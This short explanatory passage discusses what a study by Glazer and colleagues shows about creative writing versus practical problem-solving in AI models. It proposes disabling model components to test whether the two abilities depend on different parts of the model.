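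The study by Glazer and colleagues is much weaker evidence about practical ingenuity, because they didn't test whether the models could solve practical problems. They describe this as an open question. Pushing a model towards creative writing could make its repairs better or worse. It might help the model think of using the paint roller's handle as a lever, but it might also lead the model to claim wrongly that the handle is strong enough.

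The same method could answer the question directly. Researchers would find the components that matter most for stories and those that matter most for practical problems, then disable each set in turn and test both abilities. If disabling each set harmed mainly the ability it was chosen for, this double dissociation would be good evidence that the two abilities depend partly on different components. If both abilities declined each time, the researchers would have to check that the model could still write clear sentences and follow instructions, because losing either of those would harm both stories and solutions to practical problems.
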